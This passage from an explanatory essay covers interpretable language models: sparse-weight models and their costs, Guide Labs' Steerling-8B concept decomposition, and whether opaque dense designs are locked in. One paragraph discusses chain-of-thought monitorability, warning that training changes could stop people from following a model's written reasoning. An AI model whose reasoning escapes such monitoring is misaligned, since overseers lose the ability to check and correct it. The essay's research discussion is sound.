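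recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

*L*₀ is the model's original loss, *L*₁ the loss without the weight, and *L*ᵣ the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. If these are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.02, the recovery is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. It also had to cover no more than half the text, since a rule that covered everything would always pass.

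In the strictest version of the test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in even the sparse models have no short description that works.

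### What sparsity costs

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as a dense model of similar ability. OpenAI's researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports both problems.

Hardware is part of the reason, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do this at about 989 trillion operations per second, but it does other operations at only about 60 trillion per second. Nonzero weights scattered among zeros do not form solid blocks, so the chip usually can't use its faster circuits on them.

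Gao and colleagues at OpenAI argue that sparse models would remain less efficient than dense ones even on chips designed for them, because such chips would need extra wiring to bring each weight separately to where it is used. They see plenty of room for improvement, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. If they are right, the hardware lottery may explain some of the disadvantage, but the rest would exist whatever the industry had adopted first.

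OpenAI researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translator between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents this approach and more efficient training as the two ways forward.

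Developers may also be able to convert part of a finished model into a more readable form. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes attention sparse without worsening the model's original loss. The relevant computation then involves fewer heads and connections, though the paper warns against treating these as a complete explanation. If such conversions work in large models, developers could make the established design easier to read without abandoning it.

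### Steerling and its named concepts

Steerling-8B, one of the two models in the medical triage study, takes a less demanding approach in which most of the network remains opaque but the last step is readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how their company, Guide Labs, built it.

An ordinary language model turns its final activations directly into a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits them into three parts:

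final activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are more than 33,000 named ideas, each with its own direction and strength. The model learned the unknown concepts without labels, and the remainder is whatever the other two parts miss. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

score = part from known concepts + part from unknown concepts + part from remainder

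Suppose "aspirin" has a score of 5, with 3 from the known concept "pain relief", 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "pain relief" at this step lowers the score to exactly 2. Steerling calculates the score by adding these parts, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates what an ordinary model computes.

To train the model this way, Guide Labs had to label its training text with concepts. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, and the researchers merged about 500 million tags into the list of concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the full collection of about 11 billion passages. The labels do not show which token in a passage expresses a concept, so the training uses the chance that at least one does:

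chance for the passage = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *k*ₙ)

where *k*₁ to *k*ₙ are the model's estimates for the individual tokens. Two tokens with estimates of 0.5 give the passage a chance of 0.75.

Investigators can also test which words in a prompt affected Steerling's output. Because the model learned language by filling in hidden words, they can hide a word and measure how the output changes. Most language models did not train on text with gaps, so their output may change more because the gap is unfamiliar than because the word is missing. Users can look up training passages that resemble an output, though Guide Labs does not claim that those passages caused it.

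None of this explains how the earlier layers came to activate "pain relief". Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made the whole model understandable. They also warn that a concept's name may be incomplete, since a direction for "sports" could also carry information about gender. Editing Steerling's concepts did little good in the triage study, which points to another limit. An exact account of the last step is of little use if the answer depends mainly on the unknown concepts and the remainder.

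Designing a model to be readable seems to reduce its efficiency only slightly. The part of Steerling that handles concepts contains 4% of its weights, and Guide Labs expects the share to fall below 1% in the largest models. The researchers trained models with and without this part, over a range of computing budgets spanning up to about a thousandfold, and found a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with size. On average, Steerling scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the effect of readability because the models differ in many other ways. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works in a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

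### Is the opaque design locked in?

Several features of the AI industry resemble Arthur's model. Developers reuse components, as they did with CLIP, and a model's habits can pass to its successors through training data, as ChatGPT's goblins did. Chips and software suit dense networks. Madsen and colleagues call the usual kind of language model, which writes one token at a time, a "tempting default" because developers have years of shared experience training it. Each new model adds to that experience. Replacing a model inside a larger system can also be slow, as DoorDash expected, even when the new model has the same basic design.

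Models can also become harder to read within the established design. Korbak and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that people can follow a model's written reasoning only because of how developers currently build and train models, and that further reinforcement learning or designs that reason without words could take away this ability. OpenAI likewise calls relying entirely on written reasoning "brittle".

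But unlike Arthur's buyers, who keep the technology they first chose, AI companies often replace their models within months. They could change the design with each new model, though so far they have mostly trained larger or better models of the same general kind.

Falling costs would make sparse models practical for some users sooner than for others. Suppose the cost of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, for sparse and dense models alike. A sparse model that costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an equally capable dense one would be two to three years behind. A company competing to have the most capable model could not accept that delay, but a hospital that needs only a fixed level of ability could wait until a readable model became affordable, provided that sparse models can grow that large. Arthur's model allows for such a divided market, because two technologies can coexist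 once further adoption stops improving them.

The opaque design may also be easier to understand than it seems. If Cammarata is right that individual neurons are mostly understandable, developers would gain less by switching to a more transparent one, so lock-in would do less harm.

The evidence suggests that sparse models are very inefficient, largely because of their design. Delaying the release of ChatGPT would not have made scattered weights much faster to multiply. Lock-in is a more plausible explanation for any continued neglect of concept-based models like Steerling, because the reported penalty for using them is so small. But Guide Labs published its results only in August 2026, so the lack of adoption by large developers is not yet strong evidence of lock-in.

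### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful experiment would be to train large opaque and readable models with the same data, computing power and tuning effort. If the readable model did much worse, the opaque design would have a real advantage. If it did equally well and developers still ignored it, lock-in would be a serious possibility, though developers might also be ignoring harm to people who are not their customers. A rule that made them pay for that harm would help separate the two explanations, because if they then switched readily, the problem was probably their incentives.

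Another test would be to fund several generations of readable models and see whether the cost gap narrows. If the extra cost of sparse models fell from 500 times to 50 and then to 5, much of the original gap would have come from lack of development, as Arthur suggests for the steam engine. If it stayed near 500 despite a determined effort, the subsidies would be supporting a design that remains expensive.

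New companies would provide a useful comparison because they have no old products to protect. If they choose readable models while established companies with similar needs do not, the cost of switching is probably holding the established companies back. If both choose opaque models, their dependence on the same chips, software and trained staff could still explain the choice, so researchers would also need to ask which alternatives each company considered and why it rejected them.

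If one accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's distinction between bad luck and avoidable error, whether choosing an opaque model is an error also depends on when the choice is made. Developers who chose dense language models in 2020 could hardly have chosen better, because no readable alternative had similar ability. If an equally good readable model exists in 2028, a developer that rejects it would be making an avoidable error.
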